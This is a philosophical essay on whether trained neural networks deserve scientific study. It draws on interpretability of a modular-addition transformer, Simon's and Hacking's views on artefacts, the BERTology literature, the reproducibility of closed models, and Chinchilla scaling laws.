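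In his 2022 post in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls large models "trained (but undesigned) systems". He argues that designing something means having a specific purpose in mind for it, and that developers of large models often don't know what their models can do until somebody tries. For example, researchers found that GPT-3, a language model of that time, did better on reasoning questions if they added the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Kambhampati remarks that civil engineers, by contrast, don't celebrate when a bridge turns out to do something they never designed it to do.

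This confuses two ways in which a thing can be undesigned. Its makers may have had no specific purpose for it, or they may not have chosen how it would work, and only the second leaves a mechanism for researchers to discover. A laptop has no specific purpose, yet engineers designed it in great detail. A network can have a completely specific purpose, such as adding two numbers, even though nobody chose its method.

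Ayonrinde and Jaburi focus on that second sort. They call interpretability a "strange science" for this reason, since researchers have to experiment on functions they already have in full, whereas a mathematician normally learns about a function by proving theorems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability researchers mostly want to know why a network handles inputs outside its training data as it does. To explain this, researchers have to posit features, which no one can read off individual weights, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. They add that every such explanation brings in some human theory. For example, a researcher whose tool looks for features as directions among the activations, with only a few active at a time, has already assumed that features are like that.

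### A network that adds by rotating

People can choose how to build and train a network and still know little about the method it learns, even when the network is small. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and any larger total wraps round, as on a clock face with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly got those right but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the other sums right.

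By then the network was treating each number as a rotation. For a whole number $k$, called a frequency, the number $a$ becomes a rotation through the angle $w_k a$, where

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

When $k$ is 14, for example, each unit is worth 14/113 of a full turn, or about 45 degrees. The table of weights that encodes the inputs supplies the cosine and sine of this angle for $a$ and for $b$. The middle of the network then combines them, approximately, according to the standard formulas for the sum of two angles. If $\alpha$ stands for $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for $w_k b$, so that $\alpha+\beta$ is $w_k(a+b)$, the formulas are:

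$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

This handles the wrap-around automatically. A rotation by 113 units is exactly $k$ full turns, so 120 and 7 end up at the same point on the circle.

The last part of the network gives every possible answer $c$ a score, using a third formula of the same type, in which $\gamma$ stands for $w_k c$:

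$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

The right answer scores 1, the maximum. With a single frequency, though, some wrong answers score almost as high. When $k$ is 14, eight units are almost exactly one full turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network avoids this problem by adding the scores, with different weights, at five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores −0.990, which pulls its total well below that of the right answer.

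To test this account, Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies, to the table of weights that encodes the inputs. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size, and later parts of the network used five of those. The researchers then examined the weights that turn the activity of the network's 512 hidden units into scores. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced these weights with an error of less than 0.55 per cent. The activity that each pattern picks out closely followed the cosine or sine of $w_k(a+b)$, as the method requires. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple formula in a single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in the unit's activity.

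A network could contain the waves without relying on them, so the researchers also intervened. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the network's error significantly, while deleting everything except the five cut it by 70 per cent. The error was already tiny, so the improvement has no practical importance, but it is good evidence about the network's method. Nanda and colleagues reason that a memorised table of answers would be spread over all the frequencies, so losing most of them should damage a network that relied on such a table.

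These tests check more than whether the explanation gives the right answers, which a pocket calculator could also do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, and the measurements of the hidden units partly test this. Nanda and colleagues say that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that they never explained how the hidden units compute the combined cosines and sines. They had shown only that the right quantities come out of that block.

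The makers of this network chose the task, the number 113, the examples, the architecture and the learning rule. They knew what it was for and what would count as success, so they had all the privilege that Thomasson's argument could support. But choosing a task only determines which answers are right, and a lookup table can give those answers too. The network appears to have memorised its examples before it learned to use rotations, so two different methods fitted the same task and data at different times. A mathematician might well have guessed that rotations would be involved, because they are a natural way to represent this kind of arithmetic, but she would still have had to look inside the network to check.

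Nor would the recipe have told her the frequencies. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks in the same way except for the random numbers involved. These also used rotations, but one had settled on the frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another on 40, 44 and 53. (With other architectures, networks can learn a different method for the same task, which researchers call "pizza" to distinguish it from this "clock", as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes, while *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds the same trigonometric steps in a network trained to multiply.)

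### Is knowing the weights enough?

Someone could object that the makers understood this network all along. They could print out each of its about 200,000 weights, and they knew that every hidden unit multiplies, adds and sets negative results to zero. On this view, there is nothing else in the network to know about, and if we understand one unit, we understand 512 of them.

The objection is right that everything true of the network's method follows from its weights and the rules of arithmetic. But people don't know everything that follows from what they know. Every chess player knows the rules of chess, which determine whether White can always force a win, yet nobody knows whether White can. Similarly, the adding network's weights determine that it uses frequency 14, but a person could look at them for a long time without suspecting that it uses frequencies at all.

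Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the point with the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: what a system computes and why, what procedure and representations it uses, and how physical material carries the procedure out. The makers of the adding network knew that it computed sums modulo 113 and knew the arithmetic it used, but not the procedure at the level in between. Understanding a single unit doesn't reveal that procedure, because the cosine of $w_k(a+b)$ appears only when the network combines the activity of many units.

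The makers could already work out the network's answer to any sum, but if they also know its procedure, they can tell which experiments are worth doing and predict the results. A person who knows about the rotations can predict that the network will keep working without 51 of the frequencies but do worse without any one of the other five. Someone who had only the weights could run the same experiment but would have no reason to think of it. Understanding is a matter of degree, and the makers of a network understand it far better than a passer-by does. But the sceptic's argument requires them to understand it so well that nothing is left to discover, and the makers of the adding network clearly did not.

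### Grown or built

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that "neural networks aren't built; they're grown". Others will find this an exaggeration, because engineers choose the whole training recipe, including which answers to reward. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document, called the Model Spec and the constitution respectively, that sets out how their models should behave, and they use these documents in training. If a model then mostly behaves as its document describes, the company could reasonably claim to have done more than grow it.

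Design choices also affect the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues trained their network with weight decay, a rule that pushes the weights towards zero. When they left it out and put no similar constraint in its place, their networks on this task memorised the training examples and never learned to do sums outside them. By using weight decay, the makers influenced which method the network learned, though they did not choose the method itself. An engineer who knows this can make a general solution more likely without knowing what it will be.

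Developers therefore help shape their models. But a document that describes how a model should behave doesn't determine which features and circuits will produce that behaviour, or whether it will appear at all. Thomasson's argument implies that if Anthropic defines a kind of assistant as one that largely behaves as the constitution describes, Anthropic can't be largely wrong about what such an assistant is. It can still be wrong about whether it has made one, just as the pencil manufacturers in Nelson's story were wrong about whether they had made pencils. It has to test its models to find out, and a more detailed specification leaves more to test.

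Farmers and breeders have been making things that grow for thousands of years. In the 1960s, plant breeders spread varieties of wheat with short stalks, which can carry a heavy head of grain without falling over. They had selected the short stalk on purpose, but molecular biologists did not show until 1999 that the genes responsible make the plant respond less to a hormone that causes growth. Dog breeders even have written specifications. Kennel clubs publish a standard for how each breed should look and behave, and the dachshund standard calls for short legs. Breeders had been producing short-legged dogs for centuries when geneticists reported in 2009 that dachshunds, corgis and basset hounds owe their short legs to an extra copy of a single gene.

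Wheat and dachshunds are both made and grown, and biologists still had things to discover about them that the breeders' intentions didn't reveal. The comparison with networks is limited, though, because breeders alter a small part of an organism that already has a long evolutionary history. A network usually starts from random numbers, so the recipe accounts for much more of what it becomes. A sceptic could add that biologists care about the wheat gene mainly because the hormone works in plants generally, including wild ones, rather than because people bake with wheat. That seems fair, and it suggests that the rotations in the adding network would be of more scientific interest if we could learn something from them about other networks.

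If networks are partly grown, their history may also explain things about them that their purpose does not. Naomi Saphra, a machine learning researcher, argued this in her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*. She compared researchers who study only the finished network to biologists who try to explain an animal without evolution. Such researchers tend to assume that whatever they find has a function in the finished network, when it may be a side effect of training or a leftover from an earlier stage.

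The adding network may contain an example. It has four attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring together information from different positions in the input. Two of them help to multiply the cosines and sines, as the method requires. The other two only make the encoded numbers larger, which seems pointless because larger weights in the input table would have had the same effect. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay kept those weights small, and that the network came to use two of its heads to compensate. If so, someone who knew only what the network was for would find those heads puzzling, because the explanation would lie in how people trained it.

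## Earlier sciences of made things, and the objection that products do not last

Researchers can discover things about a network that its makers don't know, but the same was once true of many machines that nobody studies any more. A sceptic could say that such discoveries are worth having only while people use the machine. Earlier sciences of made things give some idea of which discoveries outlast the machines.

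### Things that could have been otherwise

The classic defence of a science of artefacts comes from Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found artificial intelligence research. Simon (1996) points out in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969, that corn and cattle are products of human ingenuity, and that artefacts obey the laws of nature like everything else. He thinks artefacts are awkward to study scientifically because they could easily have been different. The melting point of gold follows from natural law, but a company or a computer would be different if people had wanted something else from it, so by describing it we might learn only what they wanted.

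Simon's solution is to separate an artefact's inner environment, meaning its materials and how they fit together, from the outer environment in which it works. When an artefact suits its task well, an observer can predict its behaviour from the task alone and learns almost nothing about the inside. A bridge in ordinary use behaves as a level surface. Under too heavy a load, its behaviour starts to depend on its materials, and the observer learns something that doesn't follow from its purpose. Simon says the properties of the inner system "show through" when it can't fully meet the demands on it, and he looks to those cases for the facts that a science of artefacts could study.

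The network that adds by rotating fits this description. Its right answers gave no sign of the rotations, and Nanda and colleagues' deletion of some of its frequencies was rather like overloading a bridge on purpose.

Simon thinks that people can study computers "as we would rabbits or chipmunks". His example is time-sharing, which let many people use one large computer at once. The designers of these systems had only fragments of theory, and most of their predictions of performance were badly wrong, so they had to build the systems, watch what happened and modify them. They found that adding one more program could bring a busy machine almost to a halt. The computer scientist Peter Denning explained in 1968 that this happens when the data the programs are using no longer fit in memory, so the machine spends its time moving data in and out. The machines of the 1960s are long gone, but universities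 still teach Denning's explanation because any computer that shares a limited memory among programs can fail in this way.

A sceptic can accept all of this. The engineers studied time-sharing to build better systems. Simon shows that people can have empirical knowledge of artefacts, but he doesn't show that this knowledge is worth having for its own sake. When he compares the pleasure of finding a hidden pattern to that of music and painting, he is writing about natural science and mathematics.

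Newell and Simon (1975) go further in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, claiming that every new machine and every new program is an experiment. They acknowledge that society wants computers for practical purposes, but say that basic scientists build them to discover new phenomena. They had in mind very general discoveries, like the doctrine that all living things consist of cells. Their own candidate is the hypothesis that only systems that store and manipulate symbols in certain ways can be generally intelligent, and that any such system can be if it is large enough and suitably organised. Results from a machine can still be evidence for or against such a hypothesis long after the machine is scrapped.

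Trained networks fit the lecture less well in two respects. Newell and Simon say that programs are not black boxes, because people designed them and can open them up. If a program for proving theorems fails, a few runs and a look at the code will show why, so nobody needs to build a hundred copies and compare them statistically. Inspecting a network's weights reveals far less, and a researcher may well have to train many copies to learn which of its features are accidents. A new commercial model is also a poor experiment, because the company has usually changed the data, the size and the training all at once and may not publish what it changed.

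### Effects that exist only where people produce them

Physicists, too, study things that people bring about. The philosopher Ian Hacking argues in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that a chief role of experiment is to create phenomena. One of his examples is the Hall effect. In 1879 the physicist Edwin Hall passed an electric current along a strip of gold leaf in a magnetic field and detected a small voltage across the strip. Hacking holds that this effect did not exist in a pure form until Hall built the apparatus, because outside laboratories many other things happen at once.

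Hacking meant that people create only some of the things physicists study. *Did Hacking Convert?* quotes a later remark in which he says he thought of the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of a metal) as created "in a pure state", but did not think of electrons as created.

*Science, Technology and Experiments; The Natural versus the Artificial* (1994) argues that people create phenomena only in a sense that leaves the distinction between natural and artificial intact. If so, physics need not be a science of artefacts just because physicists create phenomena, and the sceptic can still rely on that distinction. The argument seems right, because Hall set up the conditions by choosing the gold, the magnet and the current, but he did not choose the resulting voltage.

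The same is true of the makers of the adding network. But the comparison holds only to the extent that the effect is repeatable. Anyone with a suitable conductor and a magnet can produce the Hall effect, and physicists can calculate its size from a few measurable quantities, in silicon as well as in gold. The rotations also appeared in the other networks that Nanda and colleagues trained. If they had appeared in only one, they would have been more like a flaw in Hall's piece of gold leaf than like the effect he discovered.

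### The steam engine and the alchemists

People who defend the study of machines often cite the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen had one working by 1712, more than a century before anyone had a good theory of it. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked whether there was a limit to the work an engine could get from a given amount of heat. He imagined an ideal engine that could also run backwards, using work to move heat from a cold place to a hot one, as a refrigerator does. If another engine did more work with the same heat, between the same two temperatures, it could drive the ideal engine backwards and return all the heat to the boiler, with some work left over. Carnot took this to be impossible, because it would amount to perpetual motion. So no engine can do better than the ideal one, whether it runs on steam or on air.

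Carnot thought of heat as a fluid that engines do not use up. That was a mistake, but Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson corrected the theory around 1850 and kept his conclusion. In its modern form, the largest fraction of its heat that an engine can turn into work is

$$1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

Here $T_h$ is the temperature at which the engine takes in heat and $T_c$ is the temperature at which it releases the rest, both measured from absolute zero. An engine with a boiler at 150°C (423 kelvin) and a condenser at 40°C (313 kelvin) can therefore turn at most 26 per cent of its heat into work.

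In 2017, two researchers disagreed about whether machine learning was following the same path. Ali Rahimi, who worked at Google, said in a prize lecture at the field's main conference that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had made real advances in metallurgy, dyes and glass, but they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He wanted systems that affect people's health or public debate to rest on knowledge that others could verify, and he called for more simple experiments to show why techniques work. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied that the comparison was wrong. He wrote that useful devices had nearly always come before their theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, and the computer before computer science. He also warned that researchers had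 once abandoned neural networks for years because the theory was lacking, even though the networks worked.

LeCun's list shows that a theory can arrive late, but he chose cases in which one did arrive. Some inventions, such as the zip fastener, work very well and have never led to a science. Alchemy could also go on the list, since chemists kept much of the alchemists' equipment and many of their substances while abandoning their theories. So the two men's analogies are compatible. They disagreed mainly about how carefully people should work while they wait for a theory, and neither was asking whether any particular network deserves study.

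Thermodynamics doesn't help much with that question either, because it is about heat and work. The formula contains only two temperatures, whatever the engine's design or maker, so it also applies to gas turbines and, with the engine reversed, to refrigerators. The principle behind it is older than steam power. Simon recounts that more than two centuries before Carnot, the Dutch physicist Simon Stevin used the impossibility of perpetual motion to work out how weights balance on a slope. The precedent therefore supports looking for general principles by studying machines. For networks, such a principle might be a law of training that held across many architectures. The precedent doesn't support studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, unless that study leads to something general.

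Studying one product does sometimes lead to something general. In the winter of 1763–64, James Watt was repairing the University of Glasgow's small model of a Newcomen engine, which ran out of steam after a few strokes. He found that most of the steam went to reheating the cylinder, which the engine cooled at every stroke. He was also surprised at how much cold water a little steam could heat. His friend Joseph Black explained that this was due to latent heat, the heat that steam gives up when it condenses. A fault in one model had led Watt to a property of all steam, but Black had already discovered latent heat by other means, and Watt could not have known beforehand that this repair would teach him more than others had.

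### Machines as actors

In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) propose another way to study made things, modelled on the study of animals. They would treat intelligent machines "not as engineering artefacts, but as a class of actors" with their own patterns of behaviour. They don't claim that machines are responsible for what they do. When a dog bites someone, they say, we hold the owner responsible, but it still helps to know how dogs behave.

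Their framework comes from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, who distinguished four questions about anything an animal does. The table shows these questions adapted to machines.

| Question | About an animal | About a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What triggers the behaviour, and how does the body produce it? | Which algorithms and sensors make a driverless car change lanes? |
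| Development | How did this animal acquire it? | Did engineers program it, or did it come from the training data? |
| Function | How does it help the animal survive and reproduce? | Why do companies keep and copy machines that behave like this? |
| Evolution | What did it develop from in the animal's ancestors? | Which earlier designs did engineers reuse? |

A full explanation needs all four answers. The human hand is good for grasping, but part of its structure makes sense only because it evolved from the fin of a fish. In the same way, Rahwan and colleagues suggest, an algorithm may respond to some features of its input and ignore others because of which features mattered in an early successful program. Explaining function also means looking at causes outside the machine. A social media site that doesn't try to hold people's attention may go out of business, so programs that hold attention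 become common whether or not anyone likes the results. Rahwan and colleagues also note that machines, unlike organisms, have designers who are pursuing an aim, and that a software update can spread a change to millions of cars at once.

This programme is better suited than ordinary engineering tests to finding things nobody was looking for. Engineers usually measure whether a machine meets a target, such as accuracy on a standard set of images. A student of behaviour records what the machine does in many settings, including how it affects the people around it, and may compare several companies' machines under the same conditions. But Rahwan and colleagues give practical reasons for doing this. Algorithms are everywhere and hard to predict, and people need to control them and limit their harms. The sceptic can accept all of this and still say that interest in a particular news-ranking program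 should end when the company replaces it.

### Do findings about products expire?

Language models seem especially open to this objection. *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, an essay by Trott (2023), reports the worry that if researchers spend years on one model, their knowledge may be obsolete as soon as the next one comes out. It also reports the worry that language models are not natural kinds, and so are no more worth experimenting on than toaster ovens. Trott replies that the first people to build a toaster oven presumably understood how it worked, but if someone had connected some wires by accident and found burnt toast, people would have rushed to find out what was going on. That is a good reason to investigate language models, but it doesn't show that the results will stay interesting for long.

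Many language models are also closed, so outsiders can send them text and read the replies but can't obtain the weights. The company that runs such a model can change or withdraw it at any time. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was shutting down Codex, a model for writing programs. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that about a hundred research papers had used it, and OpenAI then agreed to keep it available to researchers for a time.

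A change can be hard to interpret even when the old version remains available. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) initially reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 per cent in March 2023 to 2.4 per cent in June. But every number in the test was prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor added non-prime numbers, the March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it was not, so neither could do the task. They could discover this only because OpenAI was still offering both versions.

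More recent evidence is no better. Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, examined 18 papers from two leading conferences in 2024. All 18 had used OpenAI's models and published their materials, but only five were fit to repeat. They could not fully reproduce the results of any of the five, and three of them did not seem reproducible at all. Five studies are very few, and closed models can't explain all the failures, since 13 of the 18 papers failed before that stage.

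Some of these problems have ordinary remedies. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, advises researchers to avoid chat websites, where they can't control which version of a model they are using, and to record the exact version, the settings and the time. These steps make it clear which model a finding is about, but they can't restore a model that has been withdrawn.

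Still, a short life doesn't by itself make something a bad subject for science. Half of any sample of the einsteinium isotope that chemists usually work with decays in about 20 days, but they can still learn about the element because the next sample will behave the same way. Likewise, a finding about a withdrawn model remains true of that model. It may lose its relevance to other models, depending on whether the property is projectible. If a finding fails to carry over from one language model to the next, then language models are not a natural kind with respect to that property. The objection that findings expire is therefore closely connected to the objection that language models are not a natural kind, and checking whether findings carry over to new models can test the latter.

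### Which findings about BERT lasted

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is a good test case. It was the most successful language model of its day, and researchers wrote so much about how it worked that the subject became known, half-jokingly, as BERTology. Trott notes that the original paper had roughly 60,000 citations by March 2023, when newer models had already displaced BERT.

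Findings about what BERT could not do have lasted least well. Ettinger (2020), in *What BERT Is Not*, reported that BERT largely ignored the word "not". Asked to complete "A robin is not a …", it tended to predict "bird", as it would have done without the negation. Later and larger models handle such sentences far better. This is a problem for Simon's account, because he expected to learn about an artefact from the limits of its performance, and engineers try to remove those limits from the next version. Milička gives a similar warning about models that have trouble counting letters because they receive text in fragments of words. A future model that receives text in another form need not have this problem. Milička adds that when someone says a model can't do something, it means only that they haven't found a way to make it do so.

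Researchers also disagree about one of the most famous findings. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained small programs called probes to read grammatical and other information from BERT's activations. They could recover parts of speech from its early layers, while matters of meaning, such as what a pronoun refers to, depended more on later ones. Engineers had arranged hand-built language systems in the same order. But Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the evidence and found no conclusive support for such a neat separation between layers. If they are right, the finding was never quite true of BERT, so it is not an example of a result that expired with its model.

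A less famous observation has lasted longer. An attention head in a transformer gives each position in a text a weight, which determines how much information the head takes from that position. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found that many of BERT's heads put most of their weight on a marker that separates passages and carries almost no information. They suggested that a head does this when it has nothing useful to contribute. The popular models that came later have no such marker in ordinary text, but Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that many heads in these models put a large share of their weight on the first few positions, whatever words are there. The likely reason is that the weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing to contribute still has to put its weight somewhere.

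The marker was specific to BERT, but the rule about weights is part of the standard transformer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models of 2025 relax the rule, so a head doesn't have to put its weight on any token. The finding will therefore last as long as the design feature that explains it, which may outlast any one product but won't last forever. No one could tell which part of the original observation would last until other researchers had seen the pattern in several models.

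Research on BERT also improved the methods for studying later models. Trott explains that a probe can find information in a layer even if the network doesn't use it later. Researchers responded by deleting the information and checking whether the output changed, and newer models still need this kind of check. This weakens the argument from expiry, because work on an obsolete model can make work on its successors quicker and more reliable, although a sceptic might say that better methods are worth little if the things they study aren't worth studying.

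### When research changes its object

Companies train language models on huge collections of text from the internet, which contain research articles, news reports and records of people's conversations with earlier models. A new model's training data may therefore include papers about older models, so studying language models can change what later ones are like.

Milička describes Sydney, the character that users met in early versions of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Sydney had a distinctive style and was quite wilful, and Microsoft altered the chatbot over several months to suppress it. By then people had put many of its conversations online, and users could get some later models to play Sydney again. Material from research can also reappear in later models. Anthropic reported in 2025 that early versions of Claude Opus 4 sometimes produced details of a fictional scenario from one of the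 company's safety experiments. Researchers had published transcripts of the experiment, which ended up in the model's training data.

Hacking described something similar in people, which he called looping. When psychiatrists classify people, those people may learn of the classification and change how they behave, and the psychiatrists may then have to revise it. Gold does not change in response to how chemists classify it. Milička draws a different parallel, with Edward Said's argument in *Orientalism* that Western scholarship altered how colonised peoples saw themselves.

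The loop for language models differs from Hacking's. A person can change on hearing a diagnosis, but publishing a paper doesn't alter the weights of the model it describes, so a researcher who keeps those weights can repeat the experiment and get the same result. The paper can affect only later models, through their training data, which is the sort of causal influence that Boyd thinks a realist about kinds can accept. Looping does make it riskier to generalize from old models to new ones. If a new model gives the answer that a famous paper reported, it may do so because language models tend to, or because the paper was in its training data. Milička warns more generally that models are not independent of one another, since companies train them on much of the same text and sometimes on text that older models wrote. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

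### Keeping something to study

Researchers can avoid many of these troubles by working on models with open weights, which anyone can download and keep. BERT is one, so researchers can still check claims about it. In 2023 EleutherAI, a non-profit group, released Pythia, a set of models for research. The group also published the training data and 154 saved stages of each model's training, so that others could study how the models developed as well as the finished models.

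Closed models remain a problem even if a company preserves them. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public for as long as the company exists, but outsiders still can't access those weights, so they can't repeat its experiments on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. Earlier that year, Anthropic helped release software that applies a version of its method to open models, which others can use to find out whether those models add in the same way.

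Biologists offer a precedent for studying a few specimens that everyone can get. Much of what they know about bacteria comes from K-12, a strain of *Escherichia coli* that scientists isolated from a patient in California in 1922 and have grown in laboratories ever since. It has changed so much that it no longer lives well in the human gut. Laboratory mice are more obviously a human product, since breeders mated brothers with sisters for many generations to make them nearly identical. Neither is the latest or most important member of its species, but biologists use them because a scientist in another city can obtain the same strain and check the result. An open model such as Pythia can serve the same purpose, even if it falls far behind the models that companies sell.

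But biologists also study K-12 to learn about other organisms. In 1961, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei used extracts of *E. coli* to read the first word of the genetic code. The result mattered because almost all living things turned out to use the same code, inherited from a common ancestor. Mice and people are much more closely related to each other than either is to *E. coli*, yet drugs that cure mice regularly disappoint in patients. Most language models have no common ancestor, since companies usually start their main models from random numbers. If a finding about Pythia also holds for a model that a company trained from scratch, something else the two share must explain it, such as their training methods or training text.

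## Regularities in how networks train

Companies rarely publish all the details of how they build a language model, but nearly all of them use some version of gradient descent, the standard type of learning rule. If a finding about one network also holds for another that shares none of its weights, gradient descent is an obvious possible explanation.

This suspicion fits Boyd's account, in which a causal process keeps the properties of a natural kind together. One could argue as follows that trained networks form such a kind.

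1. Networks trained by gradient descent share properties that do not follow from the definition of gradient descent.
2. Their training causes them to share these properties.
3. So these networks form a property-cluster kind, and researchers can infer things about a new network from the ones they have already studied.

Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, suggest something similar when they compare training to evolution. Biologists like to say that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, and they propose that the mechanisms inside networks may make most sense in the light of training. The comparison is inexact because interbreeding keeps holding a species together, whereas training stops and leaves the weights as they are. In that respect, networks are more like sedimentary rocks, which keep the marks of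 how they formed.

The best evidence for Premise 1 comes from two quantitative regularities. One relates a network's errors to its size and the amount of data, and the other concerns the path its weights follow during training.

### How errors fall with size and data

Researchers measure a network's errors during training with a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token (a word or word fragment), averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 13.5 per cent.

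Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that a short formula described the final loss:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is from limited training. The researchers estimated the constants from their results and got $E = 1.6934$, $A = 406.4$, $\alpha = 0.3392$, $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.2849$.

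Their test case was Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher's size term is 0.053 and its data term is 0.221, so the formula predicts a loss of about 1.97. The data term is four times as large as the size term, which suggests that Gopher had too many weights for its data. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is larger, at 0.085, but its data term is only 0.142, and the predicted loss falls to about 1.92. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. It had over four times as many weights as any model used to fit the formula, so the prediction extended well beyond the cases already examined.

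One can also use the formula to find the best size for a given budget. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget a larger network has to make do with fewer tokens. A little calculus shows that the loss is lowest when

$$\alpha \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about equal, model size and data should grow at about the same rate, and the best ratio of tokens to weights hardly changes with the compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues reached the same conclusion by two methods that did not use this formula.

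But their published constants do not satisfy the condition for Chinchilla. The left side is 0.029 and the right side is 0.041, which implies that they should have trained a smaller model for longer. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) worked out why in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Without access to the original results, they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph and refitted the formula.

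| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

With the new constants, the two sides for Chinchilla are both about 0.028. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per weight, while the new one implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used. The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them. Besiroglu and colleagues had noticed that the published margins of error were suspiciously small. Margins that small would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had only a few hundred.

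The episode is mild evidence that the regularity is real. The old constants came from a fitting mistake, which outsiders found because the constants disagreed with other evidence about the same networks. The new constants still predict that Chinchilla would beat Gopher, though by 0.026 instead of 0.046. But the standard error of $B$ is more than half its value, so the data are not enough to estimate every constant precisely.

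Later work supports the advice more than the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the advice still holds after deliberate changes to the figures behind it. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula, though it fits the original runs well, predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in computation grows. *Skaling* (2026) tries a modified formula. On one collection of training runs, its error for models larger than those in the fit is about a third of the original's. The formula therefore seems to be an approximation that works over a certain range, as Boyle's law does for real gases.

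Most current models are not trained on 20 tokens per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that developers often use far more tokens per weight because a smaller model is cheaper to run. They can use the formula to estimate how much this raises the loss.

### The edge of stability

The other regularity concerns gradient descent. At each step, it computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, multiplies that slope by a small number called the learning rate ($\eta$), and subtracts the result from that weight. If $\eta$ is too large, the step overshoots.

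To see when this becomes a problem, suppose there is a single weight $x$ and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}ax^2$, a bowl with its lowest point at zero. The number $a$ measures how sharply the bowl curves. The slope at $x$ is $ax$, so one step changes $x$ to

$$x - \eta a x = (1 - \eta a)\,x$$

If $a$ is 20 and $\eta$ is 0.09, each step multiplies $x$ by −0.8, so the weight jumps to the other side of the bowl but lands closer to the bottom. If $\eta$ is 0.11, each step multiplies $x$ by −1.2, so the weight swings further out every time. The swings grow whenever $a$ is greater than $2/\eta$.

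A real network has many weights, and its loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The sharpness is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. On the usual theory, engineers should keep the sharpness below $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, or training will diverge.

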